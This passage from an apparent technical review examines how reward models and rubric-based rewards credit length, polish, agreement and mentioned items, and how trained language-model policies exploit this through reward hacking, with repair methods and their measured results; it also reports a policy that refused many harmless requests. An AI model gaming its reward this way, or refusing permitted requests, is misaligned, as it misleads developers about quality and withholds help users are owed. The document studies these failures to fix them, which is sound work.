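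Other errors start with the raters. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* cites Sharma and colleagues' 2023 work on sycophancy to support the claim that reward models learn shallow proxies for what people intend. If raters like to be told they are right, fitting their ratings more closely won't stop the reward model from crediting agreement, though giving the raters different instructions might.

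Comparisons can also provide very little information. In Anthropic's data, GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two responses in 73% of pairs, and when Revel and colleagues read some of the pairs, they often could not tell the responses apart either. Raters still have to choose one, and if their choices follow tone or length even slightly, those pairs give the reward model evidence about tone and length but almost none about substance.

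A reward model's errors can also come from the language model it is built on, not just from the comparisons it is trained on. Christian and colleagues studied what made two reward models rank words alike and found that the underlying language model had a small influence beyond that of the models' standing on a benchmark. Cleaner comparisons would not remove that influence.

### What an average hides

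Most of these methods produce an average, which depends on the mix of responses in the test set. In the painkiller example, the average credit for the false claim changed from negative to positive as polished answers became more common, although the reward model stayed the same. A developer who measured the average once, on mostly plain answers, would not expect the change.

A regression with a single coefficient for each feature cannot show the change of sign. Adding a term for the combination of false claim and polish fits all four scores exactly,

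$$r = 1.0 - 0.8\,c + 0.6\,h + 1.1\,c\,h,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer contains the false claim and $h$ is 1 if it has headings and a reassuring tone. The last coefficient is the one that matters, because it turns the penalty for the claim into a bonus. Finding it takes a response with both features, one with neither and one with each alone. For ten features there are 45 such pairs to check and 1,024 possible combinations, so a developer has to choose. The sensible place to start is with combinations that the policy already writes or has begun to write more often, and the measurements need repeating as training goes on.

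Reber and colleagues report the effect separately for responses that originally had the attribute and those that lacked it. The two figures can differ substantially. Counting flipped preferences is also useful because flips in opposite directions cannot cancel out.

An average can also hide correct changes in the sign of the credit. If a reward model credits negative words on the "worst" question and penalizes them on the "best" question, as it should, the average credit for those words could be near zero. A model whose scores don't depend on sentiment would give the same average, as would one that reversed the two signs. To distinguish the three, a developer has to look at each question separately and decide beforehand which sign the credit should have.

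## Training a reward model to ignore what does not matter

If a reward model credits length or a reassuring tone, its developer can add training comparisons that contradict the error, change the network and its loss, or edit the finished model. These repairs mainly aim to make the reward model indifferent to such features. Some researchers tested their repaired models only on pairs of responses or in best-of-n selection, while others also trained policies on them. Training a policy is a harder test than measuring accuracy on pairs, which is weak evidence that a repair worked because a reward model can be accurate and still credit content unstably.

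### Comparisons that break the link with length

In the 700,000 comparisons used in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the chosen response was the longer one about 60% of the time. A reward model that always picked the longer response would be right that often without reading the prompt.

Their remedy is a form of counterfactual data augmentation, in which developers add comparisons that show what the preference would be if one thing about a pair were different, in this case the prompt. The method takes a prompt with its chosen and rejected responses, and draws two other prompts at random with theirs. The six responses form 15 pairs, and each pair is presented with the first prompt. One is the original pair and keeps its label. In eight pairs, only one response was written for the first prompt, and that response is labeled the winner. In the other six, neither response was written for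 it, and the pair is labeled a tie.

In the eight mixed pairs, winners and losers come from the same pool, so the winner is the longer response about half the time. Together with the original pair, the longer response now wins in

$$\frac{0.6 + 8 \times 0.5}{9} = 51.1\%$$

of cases. A calibrated reward model with nothing else to go on would have given a credit of $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ for being longer, and now gives 0.04. The same happens to headings, stock phrases and any other feature that is unrelated to the prompt, and nobody has to list them. In practice Liu and colleagues kept only the added pairs that an ordinary reward model got clearly wrong or was unsure about, which left 2.4 million examples in all.

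They then used DPO to train policies on responses ranked by each reward model. MT-Bench scores conversations out of ten. AlpacaEval 2 compares answers with GPT-4's and reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Reward model | MT-Bench | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
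| RRM | 8.31 | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 8.44 | 43.2% | 51.7% | 1,722 |

The policy improved, but its plain win rate rose by only two points, and the ties added almost nothing. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, an older benchmark of comparisons, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but its accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

That fall may be related to what the method counts as irrelevant. It treats two off-topic solutions as tied even if only one is correct, although a wrong step in a calculation is wrong whatever the prompt. The rule for mixed pairs has a similar flaw because Liu and colleagues assume that rejected responses are still acceptable answers. If someone asks for help poisoning a person, a rejected response that gives the help beats a polite refusal borrowed from another prompt. Such cases can't have done much damage, since accuracy on safety rose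 by five points.

Srivastava and colleagues also add pairs that differ mainly in something relevant. In their method, Crome, a language model lists the attributes that determine quality and rewrites a response to make one of them better or worse. The better version wins. Crome then shows pairs of responses with an unrelated prompt and labels them ties. For a tie between two responses whose scores differ by $\Delta$, the loss is

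$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is lowest when the scores are equal.

In the painkiller example, the polished correct answer scored 1.6, and the same answer with the false claim scored 1.9. As a Crome pair, the correct version should score higher but trails by 0.3, so the loss is 0.85, and training raises its score relative to the other. The tie uses the plain and polished correct answers, both given in reply to a question about houseplants. If headings and tone still add 0.6, the loss is 0.74, compared with a minimum of 0.69. Training pushes to close this gap about a quarter as strongly as it pushes to reverse the first one.

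The unrelated prompt counters a side effect of rewriting. A language model told to make an answer less accurate may also make it shorter, so the first kind of pair alone could teach the reward model to credit length along with accuracy. When two answers about painkillers are paired with a question about houseplants, their accuracy is irrelevant, and labeling them a tie implies that the difference in length should earn no credit either. Srivastava and colleagues also tried labeling paraphrases as ties, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the facts, and its variations in style may not resemble those that a policy will produce.

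Crome also has a weakness, because a reward model could fit the ties by ignoring headings only in answers that miss the question. The tests suggest that the training carries over at least partly to answers that address the question. On reWordBench, which alters responses without changing their meaning, Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. On RewardBench, the version of Crome that compares two responses directly scored 87.8%, against 82.5% for RRM. The version that scores each response separately scored only two points higher than RRM overall, and three points lower on the hardest chat pairs.

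Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome with best-of-n selection and did not train a policy. With 32 candidates, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice above an ordinary reward model's in 45% of cases and below it in 22%. Selecting from a fixed model's responses is a weaker test of reach than training, because training can make rare responses common.

### Separate heads and bottlenecks

ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the network instead of the data. It has two output heads, one for quality and one for length, and their sum is trained to predict people's choices. The loss rewards correlation with length in the length head and penalizes it in the quality head. Policy training then uses only the quality head. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a policy trained with ODIN wrote the shortest answers, at 1,559 characters, and scored 8.39 on MT-Bench. Its length-controlled win rate,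 48.3%, was far above that of the policy trained with an ordinary reward model, but its plain win rate, 37.1%, was four points lower.

ODIN controls one attribute that its designers chose. Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *InfoRM* (2024), tried to limit all irrelevant attributes at once with an information bottleneck. The reward model first compresses the prompt and response into a list of numbers, each with some random noise, and computes the score from that list. Training maximises

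$$\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) \;-\; \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\,y_l\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s \mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and $s$ is the noisy list. The second term charges for information. If one of the numbers has mean $m$ and standard deviation $v$ for a given response, it costs

$$\tfrac12\,(m^2 + v^2 - 1 - \ln v^2).$$

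A number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response carries no information and adds no penalty. A number with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds a penalty of 2.3. The reward model therefore keeps a distinction only if the distinction improves the prediction of people's choices enough to outweigh the penalty.

This removes details that don't help predict the choices, but it gives no reason to remove length where length does help, and a cue as simple as "longer than usual" takes little information to encode.

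Policies trained with InfoRM nevertheless did better in dialogue. Miao and colleagues ran a simulation in which a larger reward model replaced human judges and its score served as the true reward. With an ordinary reward model, the true reward fell late in training, while with InfoRM it kept rising, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 chose the InfoRM policy's response in 54.5% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 12.0%.

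*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, the 2025 extension, adds a penalty during policy training. Responses that GPT-4 identified as hacked lay far from the starting model's responses in the compressed representation. The policy therefore maximises

$$r(x,y) - \gamma\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of $s$ over the starting model's responses. The square root is a distance measured in standard deviations, so a response that lies 3 from the mean in one independent direction and 4 in another is at a distance of 5. Unlike the KL penalty, this one leaves the policy free to change its wording as long as the compressed representation stays typical. It should do little about padding that the starting model already writes now and then, because such padding is not an outlier.

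The results depend on the task. GPT-4 compared responses from Qwen2.5-7B policies trained with InfoRM and with an ordinary reward model plus a KL penalty. InfoRM won 62% and lost 15% of comparisons on helpfulness, but won 30% and lost 38% on harmlessness. When the new penalty was added, InfoRM won 34% and lost 27% on harmlessness.

### The loss terms of CausalRM

Yang and colleagues extend InfoRM by splitting the compressed representation in two. In their reward model, CausalRM, the score depends only on the causal part $z^c$, while the non-causal part $z^{nc}$ is meant to hold things like length and flattery. The network minimises

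$$L_{\mathrm{pref}} + \lambda_1 L^{c}_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda_2 L_{\mathrm{rec}} + \lambda_3 L^{nc}_{\mathrm{KL}} - \lambda_4 L_{\mathrm{adv}}.$$

- $L_{\mathrm{pref}}$ is the usual loss on comparisons, with scores computed from $z^c$.
- $L^{c}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is InfoRM's charge for information, applied to $z^c$.
- $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ is the squared error when a decoder rebuilds the language model's original representation from $z^c$ and $z^{nc}$ together. It keeps the network from simply discarding information, so whatever leaves one part has to go into the other.
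- $L^{nc}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the same charge applied to $z^{nc}$, which keeps that part from growing without limit.
- $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the comparison loss of a second head, the adversary, which sees only $z^{nc}$. The adversary learns to make this loss small. A layer that reverses the sign of the correction trains the rest of the network to make it large, so that $z^{nc}$ becomes useless for predicting preferences.

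When length predicts the training preferences, the last term lets the network lower its total loss by moving length out of $z^{nc}$. If $z^{nc}$ records only which response is longer, and the longer response wins 60% of the time, the best adversary reaches a loss of 0.673. If $z^{nc}$ records nothing useful, the adversary can do no better than 0.693. But the reconstruction term penalises losing length altogether, and the only other place for it is $z^c$, which determines the score. The loss separates what predicts the training preferences from what doesn't, so it can't distinguish a cause of quality from a shortcut that happens to work in the data.

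The experimental results were better than this would suggest. Yang and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones, then trained reward models on this data. They tested the models on pairs in which each response had a 30% chance of including the phrase, so only one response has it in 42% of pairs. An ordinary reward model's usual accuracy of 70.6% would fall to 62% if it always scored the response with the phrase higher in those pairs, but it fell to 59.2%. CausalRM fell only from 72.3% to 70.6%, and InfoRM from 70.8% to 66.8%. The bottleneck seems to account for part of the improvement, though it is unclear why, given how well the phrase predicted the training labels.

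The evidence on length is weaker. CausalRM's average score was nearly the same for short and long solutions to mathematical problems. But those solutions answered different prompts, so differences in the undetermined amount $f(x)$ could hide a real effect of length or produce a false one.

They also trained policies with PPO. For mathematics, the results can be set beside each reward model's accuracy:

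| Reward model | Its accuracy on comparisons | Policy's correct answers, familiar tests | Policy's correct answers, new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

GoalRM adds a loss that separates the representations of preferred and rejected responses. CausalRM's policy beat GoalRM's by only about a point, but both scored well above the ordinary reward model's. InfoRM's accuracy was less than two points below the ordinary reward model's, yet training on it lowered the policy's score by 19 points on the familiar tests and 30 on the new ones. This seems to conflict with InfoRM's own results, but those come from dialogue, where Yang and colleagues found no such collapse. There, CausalRM's policy beat InfoRM's by a smaller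 margin than it beat the ordinary reward model's. So InfoRM may be poorly suited to mathematics, or this run may have used poor settings for it.

### Editing the finished reward model

Retraining a reward model for each new fault is expensive. Many reward models end in a linear head, which computes the score as $r = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the network's final internal state and $w$ is a list of weights that is the same for every input. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) changes only $w$.

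RewardHackBench is a set of 1,203 matched pairs of good and flawed answers, covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. The patterns include fake authority, missing steps in an argument, the removal of needed caveats, answers to a slightly different question, and polished prose that hides errors. For 784 of the pairs, two New York attorneys wrote or revised questions and good answers on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw while keeping nearly the same length, and law students checked the result. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark. Eight public reward models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. Scores on some patterns were much lower. GRM, for example, preferred the good answer in only 21% of the pairs where the other answer had lost its caveats.

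For each reward model, HARVE targets the three or four professional patterns on which it does worst. It takes training pairs in which the flawed answer wins and averages the difference in $h$ between the flawed and the good answer. This gives one direction for each pattern. If $P$ projects onto the space that these directions span, the new weights are

$$w_{\mathrm{new}} = w - \alpha P w.$$

Along any of the removed directions $v$, the credit changes from $w \cdot v$ to $(1-\alpha)\,w \cdot v$. With $\alpha = 1$ that credit is zero, so the flawed and good answers in those training pairs now tie on average. To make the good answers win on average, $\alpha$ has to be larger than 1. Liu and colleagues chose it separately for each model. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the good answer wins, before and after the edit:

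| Reward model | $\alpha$ | Targeted patterns | Other patterns | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3), 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
| GRM, 3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.2), 3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
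| FsfairX, 8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1), 8B | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

The gain on targeted patterns averages 24 points, compared with about 7 from fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with general data. (The paper's text gives 21.1 and reports that all eight models improved on the other patterns, although three declined slightly.) The RM-Bench gains are not fully independent evidence, because Liu and colleagues also considered RM-Bench when choosing $\alpha$. Accuracy fell in some RM-Bench subjects, such as mathematics, where GRM dropped from 36% to 29%.

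Every $\alpha$ in the table is above 1, so each edited model penalises what it used to credit. Penalising fake authority is right, but the removed directions also overlap with a general direction for elaborate, confident writing (average cosine 0.40), and penalising confident writing would be a new failure of indifference. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on the edited models, so nobody knows whether a policy would exploit the change.

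Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, did train policies after a similar repair. They start with a policy that has already learned to hack its reward, and train a new reward model to tell its responses from the starting model's. This roughly reconstructs the reward behind the change in behaviour. A sparse autoencoder then splits the score into contributions from separate features. Features that contribute unusually much on known examples of hacking go into $r_{\mathrm{hack}}$, and the rest into $r_{\mathrm{clean}}$. Training continues on

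$$r_{\mathrm{clean}} - \eta\, r_{\mathrm{hack}}.$$

In a test of excessive caution, the original policy refused 23.4% of harmless requests. Further training on $r_{\mathrm{clean}}$ alone reduced this to 10.8%, and penalising the other part as well reduced it to 8.2%. Refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%, so the policy had not become more compliant in general.

### Simple and entangled biases

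Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, asked which biases this kind of edit can remove. They subtract a direction $p$ from the internal state instead of the weights, but with a linear head the two are the same, because

$$w \cdot \big(h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p\big) = \big(w - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h.$$

The direction for length came from comparing concise and wordy correct solutions to the same school mathematics problems, which averaged 171 and 477 words. An older reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one more often when the correct one was wordy. Several newer models did so more often when the correct one was concise, and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a bias toward length, and seem to have overcorrected. Removing the direction reduced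 the effect of length in both the older and the newer models.

The edit also reduced the effect of expressions of uncertainty and, in most of the models, of an answer's position in a list. Before the edit, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of doubt. The length edit lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues used best-of-64 selection and did not train a policy. The share of correct mathematical answers rose only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

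The strength of the edit matters a lot. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the label the reward model preferred and whether it had picked the correct answer. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, presumably because the second model was already using the labels sensibly. Making the edit one and a half times as strong brought both correlations close to zero.

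The method worked less well on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could otherwise answer and had the user suggest a wrong answer, which the five models then favoured in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement reduced this only with side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. A single direction contributes to the score in the same way everywhere, so if a reward model represents agreement with correct and mistaken users along the same direction, the edit removes credit from both. The model lacks a way to reward agreement when the user is right and penalise it when the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues found a second entangled bias related to the writing styles of particular language models, which had correlations with reward of about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 in the worst cases.

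Length poses a milder version of the same problem. A tutorial has to be longer than a definition, and if good answers in a dataset are longer, ODIN's loss would penalise even a perfect reward. Fein and colleagues avoid this by requiring only that length not affect the reward when correctness is fixed. This condition is easy to check in school mathematics but much harder to check for an essay.

### What developers must know beforehand

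ODIN requires someone to name the irrelevant attributes before removing them, a common objection to these methods. HARVE needs examples of each pattern, and IR³ needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled cases of hacking, which, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge, limits its use against behaviour that nobody has anticipated. The other methods rely on assumptions instead of a list. RRM assumes that features unrelated to the prompt don't matter, and Crome assumes that a language model can name every feature that does. InfoRM and CausalRM assume that shortcuts predict the training preferences less well than quality does. Crome's assumption seems the safest, because a developer can check a short list of what matters. Srivastava and colleagues prove for an idealised case that Crome's error grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that changing a relevant attribute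 leaves the spurious ones unchanged, but rewriting text often changes them too.

Removing one shortcut can also create another. Suppose that raters care about length, so that the longer response wins 60% of the time, and are indifferent to headings. Suppose also that when only one response has headings, it is the longer one in 90% of pairs. It then wins in

$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 58\%$$

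of them. A reward model that can take length into account has no reason to credit headings. If its developer blocks all information about length and retrains it, headings become the best remaining clue, and the model learns to give them a credit of $\log(0.58/0.42) = 0.32$.

Editing a finished reward model avoids this because nothing is retrained, but any smaller errors remain, and GRPO can magnify them. If the rewards for a group of equally good answers differ by 1 point for length and 0.1 for headings, length mostly determines the advantages. Once the edit removes the length credit, only the 0.1-point difference for headings remains. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales that difference up, so training now favours headings about as strongly as it had favoured length.

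## How criteria are combined, and when good content pays for bad

With a learned reward model, developers have to estimate how much credit each kind of content gets. With a rubric, somebody has written the credit down, and a formula turns the judge's verdicts into a reward. The usual formula, which Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give in its general form, is a weighted sum. Developers commonly divide it by the total weight, so that full marks are 1:

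$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Meeting a criterion adds the same amount to the score whatever else the response contains.

Suppose a rubric for the painkiller question gives 4 points for the correct maximum dose and 1 point each for five pieces of advice: avoid alcohol, check whether other medicines contain the same drug, take the tablets with water, see a doctor if the pain lasts, and keep the packet away from children. An answer with the correct dose and no advice scores 4/9, or 0.44. An answer with a dangerous dose and all five pieces of advice scores 5/9, or 0.56. Every credit has the right sign, but the trade-off condition fails because the five easy points for advice outweigh the four for the dose, which matters more.

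A weight of 6 for the dose would put these two answers in the right order. But the sum would still give credit for advice about water in an answer whose dose could kill, even though the advice is worthless there. If every answer in a GRPO group has the wrong dose, the dose score cancels out when they are compared, so training reinforces the answers with the most advice.

### Judges that credit too much

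A summed score also depends on the verdicts that go into it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the judge's errors from faults in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same responses against the same criteria but had no influence on training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

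Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check, and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

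Part of that rise could be an artefact of random mistakes by the judge. Such mistakes will newly credit some criteria even if the policy doesn't change, and they make up more of the new credits once the policy has learned what it can. Two other results are harder to explain this way. The panel's score levelled off while the weak judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

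The four runs produced 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, which fall into three kinds:

- In 36% of cases the criterion has several parts and the response meets only some of them. A criterion might require both the maximum dose and the minimum time between doses, and the judge credits an answer that gives only the dose.
- In 35% the judge credits something that the response leaves unsaid. It might count a warning about liver damage as present because the answer says to avoid alcohol.
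- In 29% the judge accepts something related to what the criterion requires, such as the limit for ibuprofen in place of the limit for paracetamol.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

### Criteria for what to include and what to avoid

The problem persisted with a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the frontier models compare the medical policy trained with that judge against the original model. With the rubric, the frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

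Their explanation concerns what the criteria reward. Presence-based criteria give a response credit for containing something, such as a fact, disclaimer or heading, while absence-based criteria require it to be free of something, such as errors or irrelevant material. Among 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts, the presence-based ones carried 90.2% of the weight and the absence-based ones 8.6%. Rubric writers find it much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead.

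During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. At the weights above, the rise adds about 13 points out of 100 and the fall subtracts about 0.2. If the policy had violated every absence-based criterion, it would have lost only about 4 points. This resembles the theorem on omitted attributes, except that the absence-based criteria have a small weight instead of none.

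Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this mechanism is correlational, and they ran each configuration only once. They did not test the mechanism directly by training a policy on a rubric with more absence-based criteria.

### The same criteria without the sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up scores across criteria. In its main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on medical questions, and its reward was a weighted sum over rubrics that typically had 20 to 30 criteria. The evaluation used two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each case, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in text.

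After training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy wrote about four times as much. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Two judges from different developers compared the medical answers without a rubric. Both also preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of the pairs it decided and the other in 94%.

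The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge used for these figures, but by 8.2 points according to a judge from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect).

The study also measured credit directly by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording the change in reward on a 100-point scale. The table compares the weighted sum with two alternatives, explained below, in which a group of criteria counts only if every criterion in it is met.

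| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice lowers the score by no more than a harmless change of wording can raise it. If the effects add, an answer that loses its key advice but names one more item scores 6.4 points higher. Grouping the criteria removes the reward for naming items but does not increase the penalty for leaving out the key advice, which is still only 0.8.

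### Why groups change the incentive

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy's response meets criterion $i$, and $W$ the total weight. Under a weighted sum, the average reward is $\sum_i w_i p_i / W$, so raising $p_i$ pays at a fixed rate:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{W}.$$

Learning to mention water in every answer is far easier for a policy than learning to make the right medical decision, so when both earn the same reward, the policy learns to mention water first.

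Now put the criteria into groups. A group earns the combined weight of its criteria, $\tilde w$, if all of them hold, and nothing otherwise. If the response meets each criterion independently of the others, the rate for a criterion in group $I$ becomes

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{\tilde w}{W} \prod_{j \in I,\; j \neq i} p_j.$$

For two criteria $i$ and $j$ in the same group, the ratio of their rates is $p_j/p_i$. This ratio does not depend on their individual weights, so the criterion in the group that the policy meets least often has the highest rate.

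In the painkiller rubric, the dose, the warning about alcohol and the warning about other medicines could form one group worth 6 of the 9 points. If the policy gets the dose right 10% of the time and gives each warning 90% of the time, grouping raises the rate for the dose from 0.44 under the sum to 0.54. The rate for each warning falls from 0.11 to 0.06, so perfecting the warnings no longer adds much to the policy's reward.

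The product can also work against the important criterion. If the policy gets the dose right 90% of the time but gives each warning only 10% of the time, the rate for the dose drops to 0.007. Almost nothing then stops the policy from forgetting the dose while it learns the warnings.

### What the experiments support

ProRubric, the method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes, uses a language model to divide each checklist into two to five groups before training starts. In triage these correspond to ruling out emergencies, working out the cause and deciding where the patient should go. The language model rewrites each group as a paragraph and adds a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that voids the whole group. A simpler version keeps the original wording of every criterion and only requires all those in a group to hold. The results, averaged over three runs,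 are:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, limit on response length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
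| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric plus that criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovers 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Length alone does not explain the loss, since answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. But the table gives little support to the all-or-nothing rule itself. A single overall score for the whole checklist did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each group, which scored 36.3. The study likewise concludes that the only feature these variants share is that none of them scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

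The triple-weight test is weak evidence that weights don't matter. It tripled the weights of the critical criteria, about 13% of the total, and set the weights of the formatting and duplicate ones to zero. That leaves about 20 ordinary criteria in a list of 30, and meeting any three of them still makes up for missing a critical one.

### Why the repaired policy is still worse than the untrained one

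ProRubric's appropriateness score is 36.8, still 17 points below the untrained model's. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives two reasons. First, the untrained model scores well on appropriateness by giving cautious answers that miss most of what the case requires, so better coverage means losing some appropriateness. Second, the rewards of the separate groups are still added together, so including more material still increases the total. ProRubric's answers average 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

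Other results in the same study count against both reasons. Fine-tuning the model on example answers, each the highest-scoring of six by rubric, gave an appropriateness of 66.3 and the same coverage as ProRubric. A model of this size can evidently combine the two, although the fine-tuned one did worse on some tests outside medicine. The version with a single group has nothing to add up across groups, yet its appropriateness is no higher.

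A simpler explanation is that a longer answer has a better chance of meeting every requirement, and these rubrics do little to penalize length. Adding one criterion, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised ProRubric's appropriateness score to 43.1. Combining ProRubric with a KL penalty of weight 0.01 gave a higher appropriateness score of 48.0, with answers of 4,900 characters, but coverage fell to 30.5.

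### Orders, gates, dropout and bounded scores

Some designs prevent good content from making up for certain failures. Shan and Shao cite 2024 work by Mu and colleagues that uses written rules, which developers can combine, directly as rewards for safety. A weighted sum can guarantee that every acceptable answer scores above every unacceptable one, but only if each critical criterion outweighs all the minor ones together. With 25 minor criteria worth 1 point each, a critical criterion has to be worth more than 25 points.

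A gate achieves the same order without large weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, mark each criterion as essential or additional. If a response fails any essential criterion, or meets two or more of them only partly, its reward is zero. For the painkiller rubric, with the remaining three pieces of advice as a second group and the dose as the only essential criterion, the designs compare as follows:

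| Answer | Weighted sum | Groups | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose, no advice | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Dangerous dose, all five pieces of advice | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Correct dose, all five pieces of advice | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the gate puts all three in a sensible order. When every answer in a GRPO group has the wrong dose, training with a large weight still reinforces the answers with the most advice. The gate sets all their rewards to zero, so training reinforces none of them, but the policy also learns nothing from that prompt.

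Yu and colleagues trained a model that answers questions about images. Across three training sets, it averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 when training checked only the final answer. Their method also changes how the judge works and how scores are scaled, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

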